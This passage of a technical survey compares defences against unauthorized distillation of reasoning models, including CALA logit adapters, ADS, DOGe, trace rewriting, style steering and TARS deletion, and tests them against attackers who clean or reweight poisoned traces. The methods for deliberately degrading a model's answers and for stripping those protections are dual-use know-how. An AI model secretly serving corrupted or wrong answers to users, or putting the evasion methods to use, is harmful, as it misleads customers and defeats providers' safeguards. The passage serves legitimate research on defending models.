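*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, from October 2026, leaves all of the teacher's weights alone, including the last layer. Its defence, CALA, adds a small trained network, the adapter $A_\theta$, which reads the hidden state and corrects the logits:

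$$z_t = W h_t + A_\theta(h_t)$$

The defensive part of the training pulls these logits towards the weakened proxy's predictions. It pulls harder where the proxy is uncertain, because a position with several reasonable continuations leaves more room for change. The utility part keeps the logits close to the teacher's original predictions and to a rougher prediction from one of the teacher's middle layers, which tends to favour smooth, ordinary wording. Each comparison covers only the 50 most likely tokens, so training does little to make the adapter promote the kind of stray word that raises DOGe's divergence.

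The two parts often pull in different directions. With a fixed weight between them, the utility part can cancel the defence at one moment and leave it too strong at another. CALA recomputes the weight at every update. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the utility loss and $g_a$ that of the defensive loss, the training follows $g_u + \lambda g_a$, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a \rangle}{\lVert g_a \rVert^2}\right)$$

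The fraction measures how far the utility gradient already advances the defence, and $\kappa$, set to 0.5 in the experiments, is the minimum allowed under the rule. Suppose the adapter has two parameters, with $g_u = (-1, 3)$ and $g_a = (2, 0)$. The fraction is $-2/4 = -0.5$, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the update direction is $(1, 3)$. A fixed weight of 0.5 would give $(0, 3)$, which makes no progress on the defence. If $g_u$ were $(1.5, 3)$, the fraction would be 0.75, and the rule would add nothing.

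The paper proves that this is the smallest change to the utility gradient that still lowers the defensive loss by a set minimum over a small step. There is no similar guarantee for utility. The proof also covers only plain gradient steps, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

The researchers trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics problems with a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B teacher and a Qwen2.5-1.5B proxy, then tested it with a Llama-3.2-3B student. The GSM8K results below are averages of three runs. Without distillation, the student scored 43.5%. A judge model scored fluency from 1 to 100.

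| Defence | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 0.9) | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| CALA, mildest | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| CALA | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94 |
| CALA | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| CALA, strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |
| ADS, mildest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| ADS | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| ADS | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| ADS, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

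CALA's traces are clearly more fluent than those of ADS at the stronger settings, and its students score three to four points lower at the first three settings. But the mildest setting barely differs from no defence. To remove about 70% of the student's gain from distillation, CALA had to lower the teacher's accuracy by nearly ten points, which few companies would accept.

On other benchmarks, CALA had a smaller distillation gain to remove. On MMLU, the student rose from 25.6% before distillation to 51.2% after training on undefended traces. The strongest setting of CALA lowered the student's score only to 47.0%, while the teacher fell from 70.0% to 63.5%. On MATH, distillation raised the student from 9.7% to only 14.1%. CALA reduced that to 11.7%, while the teacher fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

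The protection also depends on the student. Gemma-2-2B scored lower under CALA than under ADS at all four settings. CALA was less effective against Qwen2.5-3B, a larger model from the proxy's family. At the strongest setting, this student scored 67.7%, higher than its teacher's 65.1%.

Evidence for the conflict rule itself is limited. With the teacher at about 65–67%, the student scored 34.2% with the rule and 42.0% without it. But the 34.2% comes from one run, and the three-run average at that setting was 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

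Fluent text can still contain faulty reasoning. With teacher accuracy at about 79%, the researchers checked traces from each defence for the same 50 GSM8K problems, without knowing which defence had produced each trace. They judged 36 of the CALA traces and 31 of the ADS traces fully valid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the provider pays

During training, the provider has to keep both the teacher and the proxy in memory, which takes about 20 gigabytes for models of 7 and 3 billion parameters. Training 600 million entries in the last layer can add 10 gigabytes for gradients and optimiser state. Several proxies would need more, but the provider can free all of this memory once training ends.

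Fine-tuning a small teacher takes little computation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied DOGe to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma in 80 minutes on a single graphics card, and Fang and colleagues used two cards for all their experiments. Finding a good strength for the defense takes more computation, because each candidate strength requires fine-tuning the teacher and then training a student to test it.

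The provider also has to tune and test the defence again for every model release, because a new teacher has different hidden states and the old last layer or adapter no longer fits. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, this could delay releases.

Unlike with ADS, the defense's strength is usually fixed once training ends, so a provider that wants a milder DOGe has to train it again. CALA is an exception, because the software can multiply the adapter's correction by any number between 0 and 1 during generation. The teacher's accuracy is very sensitive to this number near the top of the range. In one run, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 65.1%.

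In principle, the strength of the other two defences could be adjusted in the same way. A provider could keep DOGe's original last layer and blend the old and new logits, or scale the $AB$ part of the logit matrix. Li and colleagues propose swapping between the original and defended layers, but they don't test blends.

### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose a training run costs $F$, ordinary generation costs $c$ per million tokens, and a sampling defence multiplies that cost by $k$. Training becomes cheaper after

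$$N = \frac{F}{c\,(k - 1)}$$

million tokens. With invented prices of $50,000 for training and $2 per million tokens, the 1.64-times overhead measured for product-of-experts adds $1.28 per million tokens, and training is cheaper after about 39 billion. The 2.93-times overhead measured for ADS adds $3.86, which brings the figure down to about 13 billion. A provider that serves a billion tokens a day would reach these points after 39 and 13 days. One that serves 100 million a day and replaces its model every three months would reach neither.

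This calculation assumes that the first training run works, that the trained defence costs nothing to serve, and that the provider would apply the sampling defence to every request. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even against 1.64× | Break-even against 2.93× |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 39 billion tokens | 13 billion tokens |
| Four training runs per usable model | 156 billion | 52 billion |
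| Trained defence takes 1.22× the time | 60 billion | 15 billion |
| Sampling defence covers only 1% of tokens | 3.9 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

CALA took 1.22 times as long per batch as the undefended teacher. The adapter adds a calculation for every token but uses almost no extra memory. In the same test, ADS took 3.46 times as long as the undefended teacher and used about twice the memory.

DOGe adds no time per token, but it can make answers much longer. In a test by Ngo and Chattopadhyay on 20 GSM8K problems, the average answer grew from 247 to 1,465 tokens, and generation took more than 5.5 times as long. At that rate, DOGe would use more compute per answer than either sampling defence, so the provider would never make up for the compute spent on training. The sample is small, though, and a few answers that get stuck repeating themselves can dominate the average. Their timings for all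 7,473 training problems suggest a factor nearer 2.5, which would still be too high to compete with product-of-experts.

Lost accuracy also costs money. If the teacher's accuracy falls from 89.4% to 79.9%, as it does under CALA, customers who retry until they get a correct answer need about 12% more attempts. At $2 per million tokens, those retries cost roughly $9,000 by the 39-billion-token mark, not counting customers who leave. A sampling defence applied to every customer would cost the same if it lowered accuracy equally.

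The comparison changes most when a provider can identify suspicious accounts. A sampling defence then slows and degrades only the answers to those accounts, while a defence in the teacher's weights affects every customer. The provider could spare other customers by setting CALA's dial to zero for them or keeping an undefended last layer for them, but it would still pay for the whole training run to protect a small share of its answers.

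## Rewriting, shortening or restyling answers without a proxy student

ADS, product-of-experts, DOGe and CALA all use a proxy student, so their protection depends on how closely the real student resembles it. A provider can instead rely on a general assumption about how models learn from text, such as that every student needs to see the intermediate steps, or that every student copies its teacher's style. The provider then doesn't have to choose a proxy or keep one in memory, but the defence fails wherever the assumption is wrong.

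### Paraphrased, poisoned and shortened answers

In March 2026, Jiang used DistillGuard to test nine configurations of simple defences against only the naive attacker. Each configuration altered the same 10,000 stored answers, so chance differences in the teacher's writing couldn't affect the comparison.

Three configurations had a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paraphrase the answers, under instructions that ranged from light changes to free restructuring. Paraphrasing would work if a student depended on the teacher's exact wording. Three more replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher was prompted to write. This assumes that a student learns the errors it trains on. Of the last three, two cut every answer off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the worked steps and kept only the result.

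HumanEval+ is a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. The teacher's scores in the last column are calculated from the relative losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
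| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78.4% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Results only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
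| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |

Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the student, whose mathematics score was highest under the heaviest paraphrasing. Customers who wanted code got worse answers because the paraphraser broke some programs, and the teacher's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%.

Wrong answers also harm customers much more than they harm the student. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher lost 18 points on MATH-500 and the student lost one. Wrong solutions to different problems contain different errors, so the student probably learns nothing consistent from them, while the correct solutions reinforce each other. Only the student's MT-Bench score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and that drop was small.

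Removing the worked steps was the only configuration that clearly lowered a student's score, but the cause is uncertain because the teacher's score also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes the teacher's drop to the lost reasoning, but cutting the steps from a finished answer should not change its result. The filter more likely removed or garbled many of the results. The student trained on the same filter's output, so damaged results may explain part of its lower score.

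The test is also weak evidence about whether the other defences can block a student's gains, because this student seems to have been at least as good at mathematics before it trained on the teacher's unaltered answers as it was afterwards.

Jiang concludes that an answer keeps its training value when it is reworded without changing its correctness or meaning. Jiang presents this as an observation about one pair of models from the same family.

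### Rewriting traces with a second model

Results published a month earlier, in February 2026, seem to contradict this. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that rewriting the traces cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose slightly.

In the instruction-based variants, the teacher finishes its trace and a second model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rewrites it. The simpler variant, semantic prompting, uses no student. It tells the second model to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation" while keeping the correct final answer. The assumption is that a capable language model can already tell what makes a trace good training material, and can therefore spoil it.

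The stronger variant uses proxy students, but only to choose the instruction. An optimiser model proposes new instructions after seeing how earlier ones scored. To score a candidate, the researchers use it to rewrite traces for 100 GSM8K problems, train three small proxies on them and measure how far the proxies fall below others trained on clean traces. Five rounds of six candidates make 30 instructions and 90 short training runs. The winning instruction asks for "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". Once the provider has it, serving requests needs no proxy. (A different instruction makes the rewriter plant a watermark.)

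The table gives student accuracy with the winning instruction. The students in the last column trained on final answers alone.

| Benchmark | Student | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
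| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter, a model 17 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter teacher, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its strongest model has no larger model to do the rewriting, so tests in which the teacher rewrites its own answers are more relevant. With the 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, the teacher's accuracy fell by less than a point, but the Llama-3.2-3B student's fell from 57.7% to 30.2%. With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the teacher again lost almost no accuracy, but the student dropped from 54.5% to 19.9%.

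Allouah and colleagues object that the accuracy figures don't show how much the rewriting shortened the text. In the rewritten GSM8K data that the researchers released, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, and that 71.7% of the 5,231 rewritten traces had five words or fewer. A two-word trace can contain little more than the result, so a customer can't use it to check the solution.

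The short traces would also explain the students' scores. On GSM8K, training on rewritten traces was only slightly better than training on answers alone. One of the paper's controls also supports this explanation. When the researchers told the teacher to solve the problems in dense technical language from the start, without a rewriting step, students came within 3% of those trained on clean traces. Difficult vocabulary alone did little harm, which agrees with Jiang's result on paraphrasing. If the effect on GSM8K comes mainly from missing reasoning, a provider could get it more easily by deleting the trace.

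The objection is weaker for MATH. A judge model rated 150 rewritten MATH traces at 3.83 out of 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, close to the 4.01 it gave the originals and well above the 2.71 it gave ADS. Semantic prompting, the variant without proxies, scored 3.09. Two-word traces would be very unlikely to score 3.83, so the rewriter probably kept more of the reasoning on MATH, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. Also, the data Allouah and colleagues read in September 2026 may not exactly match the traces behind the published scores. Retraining the students on only those rewritten traces that are about as long as the originals would show whether the objection holds.

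Opinions also differ on the method's overhead. Allouah and colleagues call it very cheap, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay object to the delay and computation that a second model adds. Both have a point. The rewriter can't start until the teacher has finished, so the customer can't read the trace as it appears. But a rewriter that returns only two words can write them quickly.

The gradient-based variants in *Trace Rewriting* do need a proxy, for every trace. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method takes the embeddings $E$ of a finished trace and moves them in the direction that raises a loss $L$ computed on the proxy:

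$$E^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(E^{(k)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_E L)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ was 0.08, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within 0.25 of its starting value. After ten steps, the software replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. It does not change the final answer.

Ideally, $L$ is the proxy's loss on held-out problems after one training step on the altered trace. Its gradient needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Using the proxy's loss on the trace itself takes less computation, in the hope that a trace that is hard to predict is also hard to learn from.

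All three embedding-based versions lowered student accuracy, but by much less than the instructions did. The paper does not explain why. It may be partly because the shifted embeddings have to be converted back to real tokens. A shift too small to reach another token has no effect, and a larger one lands on whichever token is closest. On GSM8K the method changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average. Another version, which directly swapped 30 tokens chosen by their gradients, had a limited effect.

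### Steering the teacher's style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay restyle the answer while the teacher writes it, so they need neither a rewriter nor a proxy. Their method relies on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that small students improve largely by copying the style of a teacher's reasoning. If that is right, a disruptive style should make any student worse.

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had their teacher, Gemma-3-12B, answer 200 problems normally and then again under a system prompt that asked for a particular style. At each layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and took the mean difference:

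$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_i^{\text{styled}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

This is the steering vector for that style and layer. They scale it to length one, written $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, and add it to the activation $\mathbf{x}_t$ of each new token:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\, \lVert \mathbf{x}_t \rVert\, \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

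Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the styled answers average (4, 6) where the plain ones average (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the vector scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). A token with activation (8, −6) has length 10, so at $\alpha = 0.07$ the software adds 0.7 times the scaled vector and gets (8.42, −5.44). The length of the added vector is always a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's length, between 3% and 10% in the experiments. This keeps the addition from having too little effect when activations are large or overwhelming the content when they are small.

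The defence has four styles:

- *Scratchpad* produces informal running notes.
- *Distractor* begins with an unrelated topic and then turns to the problem.
- *Dead-end* follows a wrong approach before correcting itself.
- *Jargon* uses dense technical vocabulary.

Steering for each style acts on two layers and stops after 50 to 150 tokens so that the model can return to the problem. Without this limit, the model could ramble in the distractor style and never reach an answer.

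The software randomly chooses a style for each request, seeding the choice by running details such as the user's identity and the time through a hash function with a secret key. The same prompt can therefore get answers in different styles, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn a single pattern and remove it.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that mixing the four styles equally lowered GSM8K scores by 9% to just over 11% for the students Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH-500, scores fell by about 10% to 12% for the first two and by 5.7% for Llama. Scores for Qwen3-8B, which they describe as a strong student, fell by only 6% to 7%, so the protection may be weakest against the students a provider has most reason to fear. The effect was much smaller on the multiple-choice tests ARC and CommonsenseQA.

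The styles differed a good deal in how much they hurt students when tested separately. The distractor did the most damage on GSM8K, lowering Qwen2.5-3B's score by up to 32%, and the dead-end did the most on MATH-500. Llama was the exception on both benchmarks, with scratchpad hurting it more than the dead-end did. The two most damaging styles also change the content of the answer, since the distractor adds irrelevant text and the dead-end adds wrong work. The results therefore support bad content as the cause of the damage at least as well as they support unfamiliar style.

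The method takes very little compute to run. Computing all the vectors took 281 seconds on one graphics card, and the steered model generated tokens as fast as the original on vLLM, but its answers were about a quarter longer, at 314 tokens instead of 247.

Steering also resists instructions from the caller. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that an instruction to use plain English cancelled a prompt asking for jargon, but didn't cancel the steering. Customers would have to put up with replies like the steered one, which approaches a school arithmetic problem with a method "predicated upon first-order differential calculus". Stronger steering can also damage the answer. In one test, a reply in the scratchpad style rounded 50/60 of an hour to 0.83 and calculated a babysitter's earnings as $9.96 instead of $10.

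For this reason, the defence is only for callers whom a separate detector has flagged. Ngo and Chattopadhyay simulated an imperfect detector by steering only part of the student's training data. The student did about as well with half of the answers steered as with none, and its performance dropped markedly only when 75% were steered. A detector that caught half of an attacker's requests would provide almost no protection.

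### Reordering and deleting sentences

Information-preserving reformulation (Ding et al., October 2025) makes milder changes. A small model removes self-talk, such as "Hmm, let me think", and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. For example, "9 × 10 is 90 and 9 × 2 is 18, so 9 × 12 is 108" might become "9 × 12 is 108, because 9 × 10 is 90 and 9 × 2 is 18".

A person can check either version equally well, but a student learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The original teaches it to write "108" after it has written 90 and 18, while the reformulated version teaches it to write "108" before it has done the calculation. The defence relies on the student generating text from left to right, as nearly all current language models do, whatever their size or tokenizer.

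The protection seems modest, however. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that the method preserves meaning better than ADS and DOGe but has a limited effect on students. A long trace contains many short steps, and moving each conclusion forward by a sentence or two leaves most of the earlier work in place.

In a paper that first appeared in April 2026, Hartman and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on the student and should be hard to notice, since an attacker can discard any answer that looks altered or ask for it again. They think ADS and DOGe visibly damage answers because these methods disturb every token. Researchers have shown that changing a few well-chosen pixels can be enough to fool an image classifier, and Hartman and colleagues look for the equivalent in a reasoning trace.

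Their method, TARS, deletes "thought anchors", the sentences with the most influence on the rest of the trace. It finds them with the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few keep returning to the same sentences. TARS selects 32 of these heads, $R$, once per teacher, and gives each sentence $j$ the score

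$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R}\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i \in D_j} A^{h}_{ij}$$

$A^h_{ij}$ is the attention from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$ in head $h$, and $D_j$ is the set of sentences more than four places after $j$. In a ten-sentence trace, the score for sentence 3 comes from sentences 8, 9 and 10. If their attention to sentence 3 in one head is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, its score for that head is 0.2. Scoring a finished trace takes one pass through the teacher.

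TARS then deletes up to $k$ sentences. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans and self-checks, and calculations only when none of those are left. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy can't change.

The attention score matters less than this description suggests. The software sorts sentences into categories by keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", and the score only determines the order within each category. Hartman and colleagues found that deleting random sentences harmed the student much less, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the keywords. Deleting sentences in random order within each category would isolate the score's effect.

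The method assumes that sentences which guide the teacher's reasoning also guide the student's learning. Hartman and colleagues support this by comparing how teacher and student rank sentences by attention. Distillation raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.7 to 0.78 on MATH and to 0.71 on MMLU. The student picks up some of the teacher's attention pattern, but most of the agreement was there before training.

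On 2,470 MATH problems, allowing up to ten deletions removed 22% of the tokens. A Gemma 3 1B student trained on the shortened traces scored 11.9%. A student trained on ADS traces scored 7.9%, but at that setting ADS had cut the teacher's accuracy from about 56% to 37%. Each student score comes from a single training run.

TARS failed to weaken any of three students on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MATH it had no meaningful effect on Llama-3.2-1B, which Hartman and colleagues attribute to that student's low score without any defence. They also acknowledge that the method will fail if traces lack the kinds of sentences it targets.

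At its strongest settings, TARS hides almost the whole trace. On GSM8K, limits of 20, 25 and 30 deletions removed 422, 434 and 437 tokens on average. The numbers level off because hardly anything is left to delete. Even a single deletion can confuse a reader. Deleting the middle sentence from "9 × 12 is 96. Wait, that's wrong. 9 × 12 is 108" leaves two conflicting results and no explanation.

Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the shortened traces can differ from clean ones. Suppose each token depends only on the previous $m$ tokens and never has a probability below $\gamma$. If the choice of deletions doesn't depend on the text, and they form $k$ separate gaps, then

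$$D_{\text{KL}} \le k\,m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The limit on divergence grows in proportion to the number of gaps, but it is far too loose to guarantee secrecy. With ten gaps, a dependence on 1,000 tokens and a minimum probability of one in a million, the limit is about 138,000. A divergence of 10 can be enough to tell altered traces from clean ones almost every time.

Secrecy also matters less than the argument implies. Noticing that an answer was altered helps an attacker only if it can get a better one. If the interface never returns the reasoning, the attacker can see that it is missing but can't get it by asking again.

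### Summarised and hidden reasoning

Commercial providers mostly withhold the reasoning or return a summary of it, on the assumption that a student can't imitate steps it never sees. This is the best-supported assumption behind these defenses, since students trained on bare answers do badly. It is still unclear how much of the benefit of training on the full reasoning a student can get from a summary.

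Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the outputs of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K and MATH. They call these outputs both "summaries" and "traces", but such commercial interfaces normally return summaries. The row for full traces comes from their main experiment, which used the open DeepSeek model as the teacher.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
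| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek, full traces | 57% | 15.2% |

On GSM8K, students trained on the three commercial models' outputs scored only two to five points below the student trained on full traces. On MATH, one of the three scored higher than the student trained on full traces. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising, because the commercial models are much stronger than the DeepSeek teacher, which may make up for some of what the summaries leave out. It does show that a student can learn a lot from what these interfaces return.

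The first row of the table exaggerates the gain. The same untrained model scored 43.5% on GSM8K in the CALA experiments, so a score of 0.8% probably means that it didn't format its answers as expected. Measured from 43.5%, the commercial outputs added about 8 to 11 points. With either baseline, summaries preserved most of the benefit of full traces on this test.

Anthropic reportedly made a similar comparison in October 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student trained on full reasoning reportedly scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point gap would matter to a company competing on the benchmark, but later reinforcement learning may narrow it. The share of the benefit of distillation that the gap represents depends on the student's score before distillation.

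A summary can teach a student so much partly because customers also need an explanation. When given a school mathematics problem, a commercial model will usually show the main steps in its answer, even if the interface hides the longer reasoning. To stop a student from learning those steps, a provider would have to remove the explanation from the answer too.

Honest users can then no longer check an answer by reading the reasoning. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a customer who reads the reasoning spots 60% of its errors without rejecting any correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the customer accepts 90 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 95.7% of the accepted answers are correct. Without the reasoning, the customer accepts all 100, and only 90% are correct. Someone who uses the model to learn mathematics, or to find out why a program fails, may lose more, because they mainly need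 the steps.

A summary preserves some of this value but can mislead. Hartman and colleagues cite earlier research in which summaries introduced false statements, and warn that compression can obscure key logical steps. A customer may then check a step that the model never took, or miss the step where it went wrong.

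## Testing a defence against students that adapt

Poisoning rarely damages every answer equally. In a typical set of ADS traces, some are sound, some contain a few stray words and some turn into nonsense. A passive student trains on all of them with equal weight, so its score includes the harm from traces that most trainers would discard. An adaptive student can learn mainly from the sound traces and may become much stronger from the same data.

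Defences in other areas of machine-learning security have failed in the same way. Libon and colleagues recount that defences against manipulated images, the imitation of artists and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules) held up against fixed attackers, then failed against attackers who adapted.

A provider can test for this by adding the attacker's options roughly in order of effort. The trainer first cleans the collected text, then selects or reweights it, then sends more requests, then uses other features of the interface, and finally trains the student further with reinforcement learning. Each stage keeps whatever helped at the earlier ones. Each also needs two control runs, one with undefended answers and one without any of the teacher's answers. The share of distillation's benefit that survives the defence is then

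$$R = \frac{\max_a S_{\text{def}}(a) - \max_a S_{\text{none}}(a)}{\max_a S_{\text{undef}}(a) - \max_a S_{\text{none}}(a)}$$

$S_{\text{def}}(a)$ is the student's score when the trainer applies procedure $a$ to defended answers, and $S_{\text{undef}}(a)$ is its score with undefended ones. $S_{\text{none}}(a)$ is its score after the same further training without the teacher. The formula takes the maximum each time because the attacker keeps its best student. A negative $R$ counts as zero. If the denominator is close to zero, even undefended answers barely help this student, so the test can't distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

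### Cleaning the collected text

Libon and colleagues repeated the original ADS experiment with the same models, the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts and one request per prompt. They focused on settings that leave the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. At the stronger of these settings, a passive student scored lower than it did without distillation, so the traces looked worthless to an attacker.

But ADS traces often contain loops. Once the teacher has repeated a nonsense word a few times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, and the loop often continues to the length limit. Deleting the repeated text takes no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student above its undistilled baseline at every setting in this range.

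They also compared several other ways of cleaning the traces. In one of the more effective methods, an outside language model marked further noise for deletion. The student then lost about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the defence no longer hurt the student more than it hurt customers. Having the student rewrite the traces gave similar results. Removing words to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse, and discarding traces with wrong final answers barely helped. A provider that tries one filter and sees no recovery therefore has little evidence that the defence is robust.

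Allouah and colleagues got much less from cleaning. They removed whole traces that contained characters from an unexpected script or long runs of a single token. At settings that left the teacher with about 83% accuracy, this raised a passive student's accuracy from 32.7% to 35.3% under ADS and from 31.0% to 36.5% under product-of-experts (PoE). Part of the difference is probably that deleting a loop keeps the sound reasoning before it, while discarding the whole trace loses that reasoning too. The test should include both kinds of cleaning.

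### Selecting and reweighting traces

A trainer doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about each trace, because it can give better traces more weight. Allouah and colleagues derive the best weights from a game between the provider and the student. Let $\pi_T$ be the original teacher's probabilities over outputs and $\pi$ those of the released model. Let $q$ be the mixture of outputs that the student effectively trains on, and $v(x,y)$ the training value of output $y$ to prompt $x$. The game is

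$$\min_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_T) \le \varepsilon}\ \ \max_{q:\ \mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{KL}(q \| \pi) \le \rho}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim q}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

The provider moves first and tries to keep the value low. The student then picks the mixture with the highest value. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the released model may depart from the original teacher, and $\rho$ limits how selective the student may be. The KL divergence would be infinite if $q$ gave weight to an output that the released model never produces, so the student can only choose among answers that model could return.

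The student's problem is the provider's problem with the sign reversed. The calculation that produced the ADS rule therefore also gives the student's best response:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

The student multiplies the weight of each output by the exponential of its training value. The sharpness $\eta$ rises with the budget $\rho$.

The provider's rule multiplies each output's probability by $e^{-\lambda v}$, and the student's rule multiplies it by $e^{\eta v}$. If both sides used the same values and $\eta$ equalled $\lambda$, the two factors would cancel and the student would train on the original teacher's distribution. In the earlier example, ADS at strength 0.5 changed the probabilities of "So", "Next" and "Wait" from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 36%, 38% and 27%. Multiplying these by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{-0.25}$ and $e^{-1}$ and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

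In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because the attacker has a limited number of traces and weights whole traces instead of single tokens. The attacker also computes the values on its own student, while the provider had to use a proxy. This difference probably favours the attacker, because its values describe the model it is training.

Allouah and colleagues implement the rule by recalculating the values at every training step and dividing the weight among the traces in a small batch. Suppose a batch has six traces, three with a value of 4 and three with a value of 0. At a sharpness of 0.5, each good trace gets 7.4 times the weight of a bad one. The bad traces' share of the total weight falls from 50% to 12%, and the weighted average value rises from 2 to 3.5.

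If the defence had instead given all six traces a value of 2, the average for a passive student would be the same, but reweighting would gain nothing. A provider that expects an adaptive student should therefore concentrate on its most useful traces. The full solution of the game makes this precise. For a given sharpness, the provider should minimise the average over prompts of

$$\log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

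The largest values dominate this sum, so a defence that ruins most traces but leaves a few excellent ones does badly.

In the experiment, the passive and adaptive students trained on the same traces and differed only in how they weighted them.

| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
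| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Reweighting made almost no difference with undefended traces, so its gains under ADS and PoE come from recovering performance lost to the defence, not from better training in general.

On GSM8K, ADS seemed to offer a good trade-off in the passive test, lowering the student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by five. Against the adaptive student, it lowered the student's accuracy by only about five points, with the same five-point loss for the teacher. PoE did slightly better, lowering the student's accuracy by seven points and the teacher's by nearly six, but the difference between the two defences is within the margin of error.

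The change looks even larger when compared with the student's starting score. The CALA experiments measured the same student at 43.5% before distillation. Both passive scores are below that, so $R$ would be zero and the protection would seem complete. With the adaptive scores, $R$ is about 0.6 for ADS and 0.4 for PoE. These values are rough because the two groups may prompt and grade the student differently.

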